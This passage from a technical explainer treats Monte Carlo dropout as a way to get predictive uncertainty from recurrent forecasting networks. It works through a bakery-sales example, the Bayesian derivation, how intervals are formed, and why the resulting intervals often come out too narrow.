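|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Near 95% | Narrow | Informative forecasts with about the right spread | Coverage by season, horizon and series |
| Low | Well below 95% | Narrow | Good centres but too little spread, as with forecaster A | Interval score, and all scores after widening the intervals using separate data |
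| Low | Well above 95% | Wide | Good centres but too much spread | Whether someone removed a bias after setting the spread |
| High | Near 95% | Wide | Little information about the particular day, as with the historical distribution | Discrimination, or the CRPS of the historical distribution |
| High | Near 95% | Similar to rivals | A bias hidden by extra width, or intervals that are wide on the wrong days | Misses above and below the interval, and rolling coverage |
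| High | Well below 95% | Narrow | Large errors and too little spread | Absolute error compared with a simple baseline |
| High | Well below 95% | Wide | A bias or a change in the series | Average error, and the dates of the misses |
| High | Well above 95% | Very wide | Far too much spread | Ratio of the spread to the standard deviation of the errors |
| Tied with a rival | Near 95% for both | Similar | Any difference is probably in the tails | Log score, and coverage of 99% intervals if there are enough outcomes |

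## How Monte Carlo dropout gives a recurrent network a predictive distribution

A recurrent network trained on the bakery's sales has one set of weights, so it gives one forecast for Thursday. To measure model uncertainty, the baker needs forecasts from many plausible sets of weights. Training 50 separate networks would provide 50 forecasts but take 50 times as much computation. MC dropout produces many forecasts from one trained network by randomly switching off some of its units for each forecast.

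### Dropout in training

A neural network is a chain of layers, and each layer is a list of numbers, one for each unit. The network computes a unit's number by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous layer and applying a simple function, called the activation function. During training, dropout sets each unit to zero with probability $p$, the dropout rate, choosing again for each training example. The mask is the list of ones and zeros that determines which units stay on.

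Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout in 2012 to reduce overfitting, in which a network fits the noise in its training data so closely that its forecasts of new data get worse. Dropout randomly omits units during training, so the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them.

Suppose the last layer before the output has four units, which add 40, 30, 20 and 10 loaves to the forecast, for a total of 100. With $p = 0.25$, a mask that drops only the 20-loaf unit leaves 80. Most software then divides by $1-p$ to keep the average output unchanged, so the forecast is 80/0.75 = 106.7 loaves. A mask that drops only the 40-loaf unit gives 60/0.75 = 80. The average over all 16 masks, weighted by their probabilities, is 100.

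Forecasters usually switch dropout off after training, and this network would then always forecast 100 loaves. MC dropout leaves it on and uses the variation in forecasts from mask to mask to form a predictive distribution. With only four units, the standard deviation over masks is 31.6 loaves. Real layers have many more units, each contributing less to the forecast. With 400 units adding a quarter of a loaf each, the standard deviation would be 2.9 loaves.

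### The Bayesian argument

Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, argue that training with dropout is a form of approximate Bayesian inference, which connects the random zeros in a network to uncertainty about bread sales. They describe it as an approximation to a deep Gaussian process, a kind of probability distribution over functions. In his doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Gal (2016) makes the argument directly about the weights, which is easier to follow.

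Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a distribution over the weights chosen before looking at the data. Here each weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance $1/l^2$, where $l$ is the prior length-scale. A large $l$ favours small weights, which make the network's output change slowly as its inputs change. The model also assumes that each outcome equals the network's output plus normal observation noise with variance $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the model precision.

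Combining the prior with the data $D$ gives the posterior, the distribution of the weights $\theta$ in light of past sales:

$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)}$$

The denominator averages $p(D \mid \theta)$ over every possible setting of the weights. For a network with thousands of weights, no one can compute this average exactly, so the posterior is intractable.

The usual way around this is variational inference, which picks a simpler family of distributions and finds the member $q(\theta)$ closest to the posterior. Gal and Ghahramani choose a family that zeroes units at random. Take an ordinary weight matrix $M$ and a mask $z$, and let the random weights be

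$$W = \operatorname{diag}(z)\,M, \qquad z_k = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } p, \\ 1 & \text{with probability } 1-p. \end{cases}$$

Row $k$ of $W$ holds the weights on all connections leaving unit $k$, so multiplying the row by zero has the same effect as switching the unit off. Dropping units at random is therefore the same as drawing random weights. A layer of 100 units has $2^{100}$ possible masks, but the only parameters to learn are the entries of $M$, the same number as without dropout.

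The distance between $q$ and the posterior is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are the same. It splits into three terms:

$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, \text{posterior}) = -\int q(\theta)\log p(D \mid \theta)\,d\theta + \text{KL}(q \,\|\, \text{prior}) + \log p(D)$$

The intractable quantity $p(D)$ now stands alone in a term that doesn't depend on $q$, so it can be ignored when looking for the best $q$. The integral measures how badly networks drawn from $q$ fit the data. Drawing one mask for each training example gives an unbiased estimate of it, and with normal noise each example contributes $\frac{\tau}{2}(y_i - \hat y_i)^2$ plus a constant, where $\hat y_i$ is the output under that example's mask. In a network with many units, the divergence from the prior is approximately $\frac{(1-p)\,l^2}{2}\|M\|^2$ plus a constant, where $\|M\|^2$ is the sum of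 the squared weights. Dividing both by $N\tau$, where $N$ is the number of training examples, gives the quantity to minimize:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{2}(y_i - \hat y_i)^2 + \frac{(1-p)\,l^2}{2N\tau}\,\|M\|^2$$

Ordinary dropout training minimizes the squared error under random masks, usually with weight decay, a penalty $\lambda\|M\|^2$ on large weights. This is the same as the objective above if $\lambda = (1-p)\,l^2/(2N\tau)$. Training a network with dropout and weight decay therefore also finds $q$. Researchers disagree about how well this $q$ approximates the posterior.

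### The predictive mean and variance

A forward pass, or pass for short, is one run of the trained network with newly drawn masks. Each pass amounts to drawing one setting of the weights from $q$ and computing its forecast. If $T$ passes on the same input give outputs $f_1, \dots, f_T$, the predictive mean and variance are

$$\mathbb{E}[y] \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(y) \approx \frac{1}{\tau} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t^2 - \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t\Big)^2.$$

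The variance is the sample variance of the passes, which measures model uncertainty, plus the inverse precision $1/\tau$, which is the observation noise. Solving the weight-decay equation for the precision gives

$$\tau = \frac{(1-p)\,l^2}{2N\lambda},$$

where $p$ is the dropout rate, $l$ the prior length-scale, $N$ the number of training examples and $\lambda$ the weight decay. With $p = 0.1$, $l = 1$, $N = 1{,}000$ and $\lambda = 0.0072$, the precision is 0.9/14.4 = 0.0625. The noise variance is then 16, so the noise has a standard deviation of 4 loaves.

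The $1/\tau$ term is part of the original method and appears in Gal and Ghahramani's variance formula. Kendall and Gal write it as $\sigma^2$ and point out that the rest of the variance vanishes when every pass gives the same output. A network with no model uncertainty would therefore still have a predictive distribution with variance $1/\tau$.

The formula for $\tau$ is easy to misapply. Gal and Ghahramani use $p$ for the probability of keeping a unit, so they write $pl^2$ where the formula above has $(1-p)\,l^2$. Putting a dropout rate of 0.1 into their version makes the precision nine times too small and the noise standard deviation three times too large. The formula also assumes that the squared error includes a factor of ½, which Gal notes many software packages leave out. Without that factor, the 2 in the denominator must be removed, or the noise variance will be twice as large as it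 should be. If the software divides by $1-p$ during training, as in the four-unit example, $\lambda$ must also be multiplied by $(1-p)^2$.

Even with the right conventions, $\tau$ depends on $l$, which the forecaster chooses. Keep the weight decay at 0.0072 and change $l$ from 1 to 2, and the trained network is exactly the same, but the noise standard deviation falls from 4 loaves to 2. Training cannot show which value is right. In their experiments, Gal and Ghahramani therefore fixed $l$, mostly at 0.01, and searched for the $\tau$ that gave the best log-likelihood on validation data, which they had kept out of training. The log-likelihood of an outcome $y$ is

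$$\log\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sqrt{\frac{\tau}{2\pi}}\;e^{-\frac{\tau}{2}(y - f_t)^2}\right),$$

which is the log score with its sign reversed, for a forecast that places a bell curve with variance $1/\tau$ around each pass. If $\tau$ is too large, the exponent magnifies every error, and if it is too small, the square root lowers the density everywhere. Forecasters can also estimate the noise directly from errors on held-out data.

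### Dropout in a recurrent network

Let $x_t$ be a recurrent network's input on day $t$, $h_t$ its hidden state and $S$ the last day. With dropout, a simple recurrent network computes the hidden state and the forecast $f$ as

$$h_t = g\big((x_t \odot z_x)\,W + (h_{t-1} \odot z_h)\,U + b\big), \qquad f = (h_S \odot z_y)\,V + c.$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two lists element by element, $g$ is the activation function, and $W$, $U$, $V$, $b$ and $c$ are learned weights. The masks $z_x$, $z_h$ and $z_y$ act on the inputs, the recurrent connections (which carry the hidden state from one day to the next) and the output, respectively.

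Before 2015, most researchers drew fresh dropout masks for the inputs and outputs at every time step and did not apply dropout to the recurrent connections. Several groups had found that noise in the recurrent connections builds up over a long sequence and obscures the signal. For example, with $p = 0.1$ and a fresh mask each day, the chance that a given unit stays on for 28 days in a row is $0.9^{28}$, or about 5%, so a network that stores last month's average sales in that unit will almost certainly lose that information.

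Gal (2015), in *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks*, proposed drawing each mask once per sequence and reusing it at every time step, on the inputs, the outputs and the recurrent connections. The unit in the example then stays active for all 28 days with probability 90%. The Bayesian argument leads to the same rule because a recurrent network uses the same weights at every step, so one draw from $q$ must fix the weights, and therefore the masks, for the whole sequence.

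Gal tested the idea by predicting the next word in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. He used LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which are recurrent networks with a memory cell and gates that control what enters and leaves it. He measured perplexity, where 73 means that the next word is about as hard to predict as one of 73 equally likely words. A large LSTM scored 127.4 without dropout, 78.4 with the older kind and 73.4 with the new kind, averaged over 1,000 passes. The best version used separate masks for each gate. Sharing one mask among the gates made training about 50% faster and gave a perplexity of 74.1.

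These results are about the average of the passes and don't show that the variation among passes measures uncertainty well, a question Gal left for future research. Reusing the mask improves predictions because it makes it possible to use dropout on the recurrent connections. When Gal applied dropout only to the inputs and outputs of an LSTM that rated film reviews, fresh and repeated masks did equally well.

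For a single series like the bakery's, dropping inputs can be a mistake. If the only input each day is that day's sales, a repeated mask with $p = 0.1$ removes the entire sales history in one pass in ten. In his thesis, Gal found this problem in a network with one input and set the dropout rate of the first layer to zero.

Besher and colleagues describe the repeated mask as the way to use dropout in recurrent forecasting networks, but not everyone applies it to all the connections. *Deep Learning-Based Metamodeling of Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (2026), a paper on imitating slow engineering simulations, calls dropout one of the most common ways to capture model uncertainty. It masks only what one LSTM layer passes to the next and leaves the recurrent connections intact. Two papers that both report "an LSTM with MC dropout" may therefore have used different methods.

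### Making the forecast

On Monday evening, the baker wants a distribution for Thursday's sales. The steps are:

1. Train the network with dropout and weight decay on past examples, each made up of 28 days of sales and the sales three days later. Choose $p$, $\lambda$ and $\tau$ using validation data.
2. Take the most recent 28 days as the input.
3. Draw one mask for each kind of connection that uses dropout.
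4. Run the network through all 28 days with these masks and record its forecast for Thursday.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are $T$ forecasts.
6. Average them to get the predictive mean, and add $1/\tau$ to their variance to get the predictive variance.
7. If samples are needed, add a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/\tau$ to each of the $T$ forecasts.

Some networks forecast one day at a time and use Tuesday's forecast as an input for Wednesday's. The masks should then stay the same for the whole forecast, as they did when Gal used a dropout network to predict the motion of a pendulum. A network that forecasts too high on Tuesday will often do so on Wednesday. Suppose each day's forecast varies among passes with a standard deviation of 1.5 loaves, and the deviation in each pass is the same on all three days. The three-day total then has a standard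 deviation of 4.5 loaves. If the deviations were independent, it would be only 2.6. The noise from step 7 also has to be added to each day's value before the network uses that value as an input, because real sales would contain this noise.

Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw their plots but found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate of the mean and the uncertainty. With 10 passes and roughly normal outputs, the estimated standard deviation among passes is typically off by about 24%. This error falls to about 10% with 50 passes and 2% with 1,000. The formula also divides by $T$ instead of $T-1$, so on average it understates the variance among passes by 10% when $T = 10$.

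### Two ways to form an interval

One way to get a 95% interval is to take the predictive mean plus or minus 1.96 predictive standard deviations. Suppose the passes for Thursday's rye loaves average 40 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the noise has a standard deviation of 4. The variances add, so the total standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{1.5^2 + 4^2} = \sqrt{18.25} = 4.27.$$

The interval is 40 ± 8.4, or about 32 to 48 loaves. Without the noise it would be 40 ± 2.9, or about 37 to 43, and this narrower interval would contain only 51% of outcomes if the full distribution is correct. The noise supplies 88% of the variance, so errors in the dropout standard deviation have little effect on the total. If 10 passes put the dropout standard deviation 24% too high, at 1.86, the total standard deviation would rise only to 4.41.

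The other way is to use the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the samples from step 7. This doesn't assume a bell curve, which may matter because Gal and Ghahramani expect the predictive distribution to have many peaks. It needs more samples, but drawing noise takes little compute, so the baker can add ten different noise draws to each of 100 passes and get 1,000 samples.

Quantiles of the passes alone leave out the noise. In the same forecast, if the baker makes 45 rye loaves, running out looks almost impossible, because only about one pass in 2,000 exceeds 45. Under the full distribution, the probability of running out is 12%.

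Recent papers nevertheless use the passes alone. *A Climate-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Generalizable Epidemic Forecasting* (2025) runs 50 passes and reports their 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles as a 95% prediction interval, although it describes the method as estimating model uncertainty. Each end of that interval also depends on only two or three passes, since 2.5% of 50 is 1.25. *From Causal Discovery to Dynamic Causal Inference in Neural Time Series* (2026) scores the passes of an LSTM directly as its forecast distribution. *SLO-Scaler* (2026), a system that decides how much computing power an online service needs, estimates the probability that response times will exceed their target as the share of passes above it, the same calculation that made running out of rye look almost impossible.

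By contrast, *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* accurately says that the variance of the passes measures model uncertainty. The noise may be left out partly because it is hard to see in ordinary training. Kendall and Gal note that people often fix the noise parameter as part of the weight decay and then ignore it. *Variational LSTM with Augmented Inputs* (2026) derives the dropout objective for an LSTM and lets the noise variance go to zero because the network's output is fixed once its weights are. That is true, but the bakery's sales would still vary even with the weights fixed.

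### Why the method became popular

MC dropout needs no change to the network or its training, so it works on networks already trained with dropout. According to Gal and Ghahramani, earlier variational methods doubled the number of parameters and took longer to train. MC dropout requires $T$ passes per forecast instead of one, but a GPU can run them in parallel.

MC dropout also did well in their tests on ten standard regression datasets, where they compared it with an earlier variational method and with probabilistic backpropagation, another approximate Bayesian method. It had the best log-likelihood on all ten datasets and the lowest or tied for lowest error on nine. Including the search for $\tau$, it took somewhat longer than probabilistic backpropagation, for example 276 seconds against 220 on one dataset. These results are for the full method with a tuned noise term, and none of the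 datasets was a forecasting task like the bakery's.

In one demonstration, Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on a time series of about 200 carbon dioxide measurements from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii and extended the forecasts far beyond the data. None of the networks captured the yearly cycle. The forecasts were wrong with or without dropout, and without it they gave no sign of the error. With dropout, the predictions from different passes spread out as the forecast moved away from the data. This happened with the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. With tanh, whose output always stays between −1 and 1, the spread stopped growing. LSTMs normally use tanh, so they may not give the same warning.

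Keras and TensorFlow, two widely used libraries, made the method easy to adopt by using Gal's repeated mask as their default dropout for recurrent networks. Zhu and Laptev (2017), in *Deep and Confident Prediction for Time Series at Uber*, used a Bayesian LSTM to forecast completed trips and used its uncertainty to detect anomalies across millions of metrics. Besher and colleagues list later uses of MC dropout, including forecasts of Bitcoin prices, traffic and rainfall.

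## Why Monte Carlo dropout intervals come out too narrow

MC dropout intervals can be too narrow for several reasons, and more than one may affect the same forecast. Some come from careless use of the method and others from dropout itself. How much each one reduces coverage depends on how much of the forecast error it leaves out.

### Observation noise left out

Suppose the passes have standard deviation $s$, the observation noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, and both figures are correct. The forecast errors then have standard deviation $\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}$, and an interval that extends $1.96\,s$ either side of the mean covers this share of outcomes:

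$$2\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.96\,s}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}}\right) - 1$$

For the rye loaves, with $s = 1.5$ and $\sigma = 4$, coverage is 51%. More training data make coverage worse. If they reduce $s$ to 0.5 while customers stay as unpredictable as before, coverage falls to 19%. For an interval built from the passes alone to cover 90% of outcomes, $s$ would have to be about 6 loaves, or one and a half times $\sigma$.

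Some methods papers teach this kind of interval. *Probabilistic Neural Networks (PNNs) with t-Distributed Outputs* (2025) calls quantiles of the passes the most natural MC dropout prediction interval because they avoid assumptions about the shape of the distribution. But leaving out the noise assumes that every outcome exactly equals the network's output.

Leaving out the noise can fairly be called a misuse of MC dropout, since Gal and Ghahramani include the noise term $1/\tau$ in the predictive variance. But that doesn't help anyone who relies on intervals computed without it. *Multi-level Monte Carlo Dropout for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) lists unmodelled noise, the dropout rate and the network's architecture as reasons why MC dropout can be miscalibrated.

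Once the noise is included and correct, errors in the dropout spread often matter much less. For the rye loaves, intervals with the right noise but no model uncertainty still cover 93.4%. If the model uncertainty is as large as the noise, leaving it out reduces coverage to 83%. The remaining causes therefore matter most when the network has little relevant data. *Prediction Inference of Time Series with Standard ReLU Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example that doesn't involve dropout. Its simpler intervals ignore the error in estimating the network, so they are valid with unlimited data but cover too little in small samples. Its improved intervals estimate that error by refitting the network to artificial series.

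Leaving out noise may not fully explain why intervals built from dropout passes alone are too narrow. In *Machine learning methods for spectroscopic information recovery under ultrafast photon pileup* (2026), a network estimates what fraction of a measurement is signal. The intervals from the passes contained the true fraction less often than their nominal level at every level shown, even though the target is the true fraction and has no measurement noise. But the network's input is noisy, which could leave the fraction uncertain even for a perfect network, so this is only weak evidence of a fault in dropout.

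### A spread that the data do not set

Training with squared error pushes the passes together. For one training example with outcome $y$, Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2021), in *A Novel Regression Loss for Non-Parametric Uncertainty Optimization*, split the average loss over masks into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-y)^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[f]-y\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(f)$$

The network can lower its loss by moving the average of its dropout passes closer to the outcome or by making the passes agree. If the spread of the passes could take any value, minimizing squared error alone would shrink it to zero. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proves this for a normal distribution fitted to an independent, uncertain target.

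Other variational methods minimize a similar term, but their objective also includes the KL divergence from the prior, which grows when the distribution over the weights becomes too concentrated. With dropout at a fixed rate, the part of the divergence that rewards randomness in the masks is constant, so it does not affect training. The chosen rate and the weights that fit the data then determine the spread.

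Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, work out what that is for a very simple network. It has $K$ units and no inputs, so it forecasts one constant, such as average sales. Each unit adds its weight to the forecast unless dropout removes it. Verdoja and Kyrki expect all the weights to converge to the same value $w$. The number of units that stay on has mean $K(1-p)$ and variance $Kp(1-p)$, so

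$$\mathbb{E}[f] = wK(1-p), \qquad \operatorname{Var}(f) = w^2Kp(1-p).$$

Let the observations have average $\bar y$ and variance $v$. The average squared error over all observations and masks is

$$w^2Kp(1-p) + \big(wK(1-p)-\bar y\big)^2 + v.$$

The variance of the observations, $v$, is a separate term that doesn't involve $w$, so it has no influence on the best weight. Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives

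$$w = \frac{\bar y}{K(1-p)+p}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(f) = \frac{Kp(1-p)\,\bar y^2}{\big(K(1-p)+p\big)^2}.$$

Neither the noise in the data nor the number of observations appears in the result. (Dividing by $1-p$ during training rescales $w$ and leaves this variance the same.)

With $K = 500$, $p = 0.2$ and $\bar y = 10$, the formula gives a variance of 0.050, or a standard deviation of 0.22. Verdoja and Kyrki tested it on two datasets of 3,200 observations with mean 10, one with a noise standard deviation of 1 and the other of 10. After training, the variance over a million passes was 0.058 on the first dataset and 0.076 on the second. With $p = 0.5$, the formula gives 0.199, and the measured variances were 0.214 and 0.249. Verdoja and Kyrki attribute the gaps to sampling, but a million passes leave very little sampling error, so small differences among the trained weights are a more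 likely cause. The second dataset's noise variance was a hundred times the first's, but the variance of the passes was less than a third higher.

By the formula, 95% intervals from the passes alone would cover 34% of new observations when the noise is 1, and 3.5% when it is 10. Matching the spread to a noise of 1 would require a dropout rate of about 0.84. No rate can match a noise of 10. With $a = K(1-p)$ and $b = p$, the variance equals $\bar y^2\,ab/(a+b)^2$, which never exceeds $\bar y^2/4$, so the standard deviation can be at most half the average, or 5.

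The passes are supposed to measure model uncertainty, so their spread should be compared with the uncertainty about the mean rather than with the noise. That uncertainty is $1/\sqrt{3200} = 0.018$ with a noise of 1 and 0.18 with a noise of 10. The dropout spread of 0.22 is about 13 times too large in the first case. It is roughly right in the second, but only because the dropout rate of 0.2 happens to suit that noise and number of observations. With a noise of 10 and only 20 observations, the uncertainty about the mean would be 2.2, and the same dropout spread would be ten times too small.

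The spread also depends on details of the network that are unrelated to uncertainty. Verdoja and Kyrki trained a larger, non-linear network on noisy observations with a constant mean of 0.5. When its last layer had a bias term, a constant that dropout never removes, the network set its other weights to zero and put the 0.5 in the bias. Every pass then gave the same forecast, so the spread was zero. Without the bias, the spread was constant and depended on the dropout rate. A network that forecasts bread sales can't rely on the bias alone, because its forecasts have to change from day to day, but whatever part of the forecast the bias supplies adds nothing to the spread.

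The variance also shrinks as the layer gets larger. In the formula, it is roughly $p\bar y^2/(K(1-p))$, so ten times as many units give a tenth of the variance at the same dropout rate. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) found a similar pattern in experiments on Bayesian deep learning. Measured model uncertainty collapsed in large models, and sometimes when there was little training data, although theory predicts more uncertainty in both cases.

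### Duplicated data, weight decay and learned dropout rates

Osband and colleagues prove a more general result for any network and any loss. Duplicating every record in the training data doesn't change the average loss, so the best weights stay the same, and with the same dropout rate, so does the spread of the passes. A baker with 100 Thursdays should be surer of the average than one with four, but repeating the same records any number of times doesn't narrow this spread.

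Osband and colleagues call the lemma "somewhat contrived" because duplicated data adds no information, but they say it is useful for showing that the dropout rate doesn't depend on the data. The lemma also assumes that weight decay stays fixed when the data is duplicated. Under the Bayesian argument, weight decay should be $\lambda = (1-p)\,l^2/(2N\tau)$, which halves when the number of records $N$ doubles. A forecaster who follows that rule will therefore get slightly different weights from duplicated data.

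This doesn't rescue the method in Verdoja and Kyrki's example. With weight decay set by the rule, the best weight becomes

$$w = \frac{\bar y}{K(1-p)+p+l^2/(N\tau)}.$$

More data make the last term in the denominator smaller, so the weight grows and the predictions from different passes spread out slightly, when model uncertainty should shrink. The change is tiny, because with $l = 1$, $\tau = 1$ and ten observations the last term is only 0.1, compared with 400.

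Gal's stronger defence is that forecasters should also choose the dropout rate from the data. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of his thesis, recommends tuning both the rate and the weight decay. It also proves that in linear regression the best rate under the variational objective falls to zero as the data grow without limit, so the forward passes end up agreeing, as they should. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) replace the on-or-off masks with nearly identical continuous ones, which lets ordinary training adjust the rate. They accept that a fixed rate is a "degeneracy" for representing uncertainty, because the network can then reduce its spread only by shrinking its weights, which it needs to fit the data.

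*Concrete Dropout* tested learned dropout rates on between 10 and 10,000 points from the line $y = 2x + 8$ with a noise standard deviation of 1. The rates started near 0.5 in every layer and fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000 points. As the amount of data increased, the spread of predictions across dropout passes shrank, and a separate estimate of the noise approached 1. The experiment doesn't show that the spread was the right size for each amount of data.

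The one-constant network allows a check. For a learned rate, the objective is

$$\frac{\tau}{2}\cdot\frac{p\,\bar y^2}{K(1-p)+p} - \frac{K}{N}H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p),$$

leaving out the noise and the weight decay, which hardly affect the answer. The left-hand term is the cost of disagreement among the passes and $H(p)$ is the reward for random masks. With $K = 500$, $\bar y = 10$ and a noise of 1, the best rates are:

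| Observations | Learned dropout rate | Standard deviation of passes | Correct uncertainty about the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.018 |
| 32,000 | 0.0016 | 0.018 | 0.0056 |
| 100,000 | 0.000000002 | 0.00002 | 0.0032 |

The spread starts 14 times too large and ends about 150 times too small. Correct uncertainty falls with the square root of the number of observations, while the learned dropout rate here falls exponentially once there are enough observations. Real networks have inputs and many layers, so these numbers won't carry over, but they illustrate a caution in Osband and colleagues' paper that learning the rate improves the approximation in the limit, with no guarantee of how fast it improves or how far off it is.

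Choosing the dropout rate by the objective can also give the wrong rate. *Deep Insights* reports experiments on a network with four hidden layers of 1,024 units each. When Gal assumed a precision $\tau$ of 20 or 50, rates with a better objective also had a better test log-likelihood. With $\tau = 10$, the objective was better at a rate of 0.5 than without dropout, but the test log-likelihood was worse.

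### Gaps in the data and unfamiliar inputs

Model uncertainty ought to be larger where the network has seen few examples. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove that some dropout networks can't show this. Take a network with one hidden layer, the ReLU activation function and no dropout on its inputs. Let $a_i(x)$ be the weighted sum that unit $i$ computes from the input $x$, and let $w_i$ be its randomly masked output weight. The masks are independent, so the variances add:

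$$\operatorname{Var}\big(f(x)\big) = \sum_i \operatorname{Var}(w_i)\,\max\big(0, a_i(x)\big)^2$$

Each $a_i(x)$ changes linearly with $x$. Replacing its negative values with zero and squaring the result gives a function that is flat on one side and rises like half a parabola on the other. This function is convex, meaning its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points, and a sum of convex functions is also convex.

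Suppose such a network forecasts a bakery's sales from the temperature, and the bakery has records only from days near 0 °C and near 30 °C. If the variance of the passes is 4 at 0 °C and 9 at 30 °C, it can be at most 6.5 at 15 °C, halfway between. With no records near 15 °C, the forecast should be less certain there than at either extreme. But no choice of weights, dropout rate or training method can make the variance at 15 °C higher than at both extremes.

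A convex variance can be correct. Exact Bayesian linear regression has one, because a straight line fitted at both ends is also well constrained in the middle. Foong and colleagues therefore checked what exact inference would give for the same kind of neural network. They used a slow but accurate sampling method and a Gaussian process, which very wide networks approach and whose uncertainties can be computed exactly. On data in two separate clusters, both methods were much more uncertain between the clusters than at them, while MC dropout was as confident between them as near the data.

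The theorem doesn't cover deeper networks. Foong and colleagues prove that with two hidden layers, dropout at any rate can approximate any continuous mean and variance if the layers are wide enough. In practice, training didn't find such solutions. Between the clusters, the Gaussian process's standard deviation was often about ten times that of the dropout passes, and adding layers didn't help. When Foong and colleagues started from weights that already gave a variance of the right shape and continued training, the extra uncertainty between the clusters disappeared, so the training objective is at least partly responsible.

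They also used the variance to choose training examples, on a dataset of 11,934 measurements with 14 inputs. Each method started with five random examples and added 50 more, one at a time, always choosing the one with the highest variance. A useful measure of model uncertainty should do clearly better than adding examples at random. The Gaussian process did, reaching a test error of 0.04, compared with 0.12 for random choice. MC dropout with one hidden layer did much worse than random choice, 0.69 against 0.22. With three hidden layers it did slightly better, 0.38 against 0.43.

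In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) sampled 15, 50 or 150 noisy points from a wavy curve, leaving out the middle of the range. A Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network fitted by sampling both had wider intervals in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. A dropout network with two hidden layers of 32 units and $p = 0.15$ had nearly the same spread everywhere. In a two-dimensional version with 10,000 training points, the dropout network made large errors in the region without data, but its variance was no higher there than elsewhere.

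This result can be right even though the predictions of Gal and Ghahramani's ReLU networks did spread out beyond the data in the carbon dioxide experiment. Far enough from the data, each pass of a ReLU network follows a straight line, and lines with different slopes eventually separate. Djupskås and colleagues tested only a short distance beyond their data, with much smaller networks and one fixed dropout rate. They write that more experiments are needed before anyone rejects the method entirely.

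None of these tests used a recurrent network, so they are only indirect evidence about the bakery's LSTM. For an LSTM that reads 28 days of sales, an unfamiliar input is a four-week stretch unlike any it was trained on, such as the run-up to the first festival since the records began. The theorem doesn't apply to LSTMs, which normally use tanh, but the carbon dioxide experiment with a tanh network raises the same practical concern.

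### Passes from one trained network

All the dropout passes share one set of trained weights. Another network, trained on the same sales from a different random start, might fit the past equally well but forecast the festival differently. Perhaps one has learned to copy last Thursday's sales and the other to average the last four Thursdays. Their forecasts agree in an ordinary month but differ after an unusual Thursday. Dropping a few units from one network won't make it forecast like the other, so the spread of its passes leaves out this difference.

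Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, found that networks sampled from the neighbourhood of one trained network made similar predictions, even when their weights were quite far apart, while networks trained from different random starts reached different kinds of solution. Popular variational methods tend to explore only one kind, and Fort and colleagues suggest this is one reason sets of separately trained networks often do better.

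Monte Carlo dropout on one network leaves out the variance between networks. Suppose each network's passes have a standard deviation of 1.5 loaves, and the average forecasts of different networks have a standard deviation of 2 loaves. The full model uncertainty is then $\sqrt{1.5^2+2^2} = 2.5$ loaves. If the noise has a standard deviation of 4 loaves, a 95% interval built from one network's passes plus the noise covers only 92.4% of outcomes. An interval built from the passes alone covers 47%.

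Djupskås and colleagues provide some evidence that this matters for dropout. Changing the random start changed their networks' forecasts most where data were scarce. When they combined dropout passes from networks with different random starts, the intervals widened in the gap and beyond the data, much as the Gaussian process's did. This requires several training runs, which MC dropout was supposed to avoid.

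Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* that the many peaks Gal and Ghahramani expect in the predictive distribution result from the design of dropout, so they aren't evidence that it covers several solutions. Once training has chosen a set of weights, dropout can only replace some of them with zero. The peaks would be there even if the true posterior had only one, and they can't move independently to match a posterior that has several.

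Le Folgoc and colleagues conclude that Monte Carlo dropout is essentially non-Bayesian. In one test, they generated data from a sum of ten smooth bumps with random heights and fitted the heights with dropout. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways to switch the bumps on and off, so the dropout posterior consists of 1,024 curves. None of them was the true curve, which therefore had probability zero, and the KL divergence from the exact posterior was infinite. Approximations with normal distributions had divergences between 0.8 and 4.2. Le Folgoc and colleagues also had to supply the noise level, because dropout cannot fit it on its own.

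*Variational Bayesian dropout* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2018), co-written by one of the method's inventors, describes a related problem. The variational objective isn't properly defined, because dropout puts all its probability on isolated settings of the weights while the true posterior spreads it continuously. The paper proposes a modified divergence, which justifies the usual training objective as a limit.

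Gal's thesis anticipates this objection. *Deep Insights* points out that a computer can store only finitely many different numbers. If the prior is also a distribution over those numbers, the divergence is finite and has the same derivatives as before, so training doesn't change.

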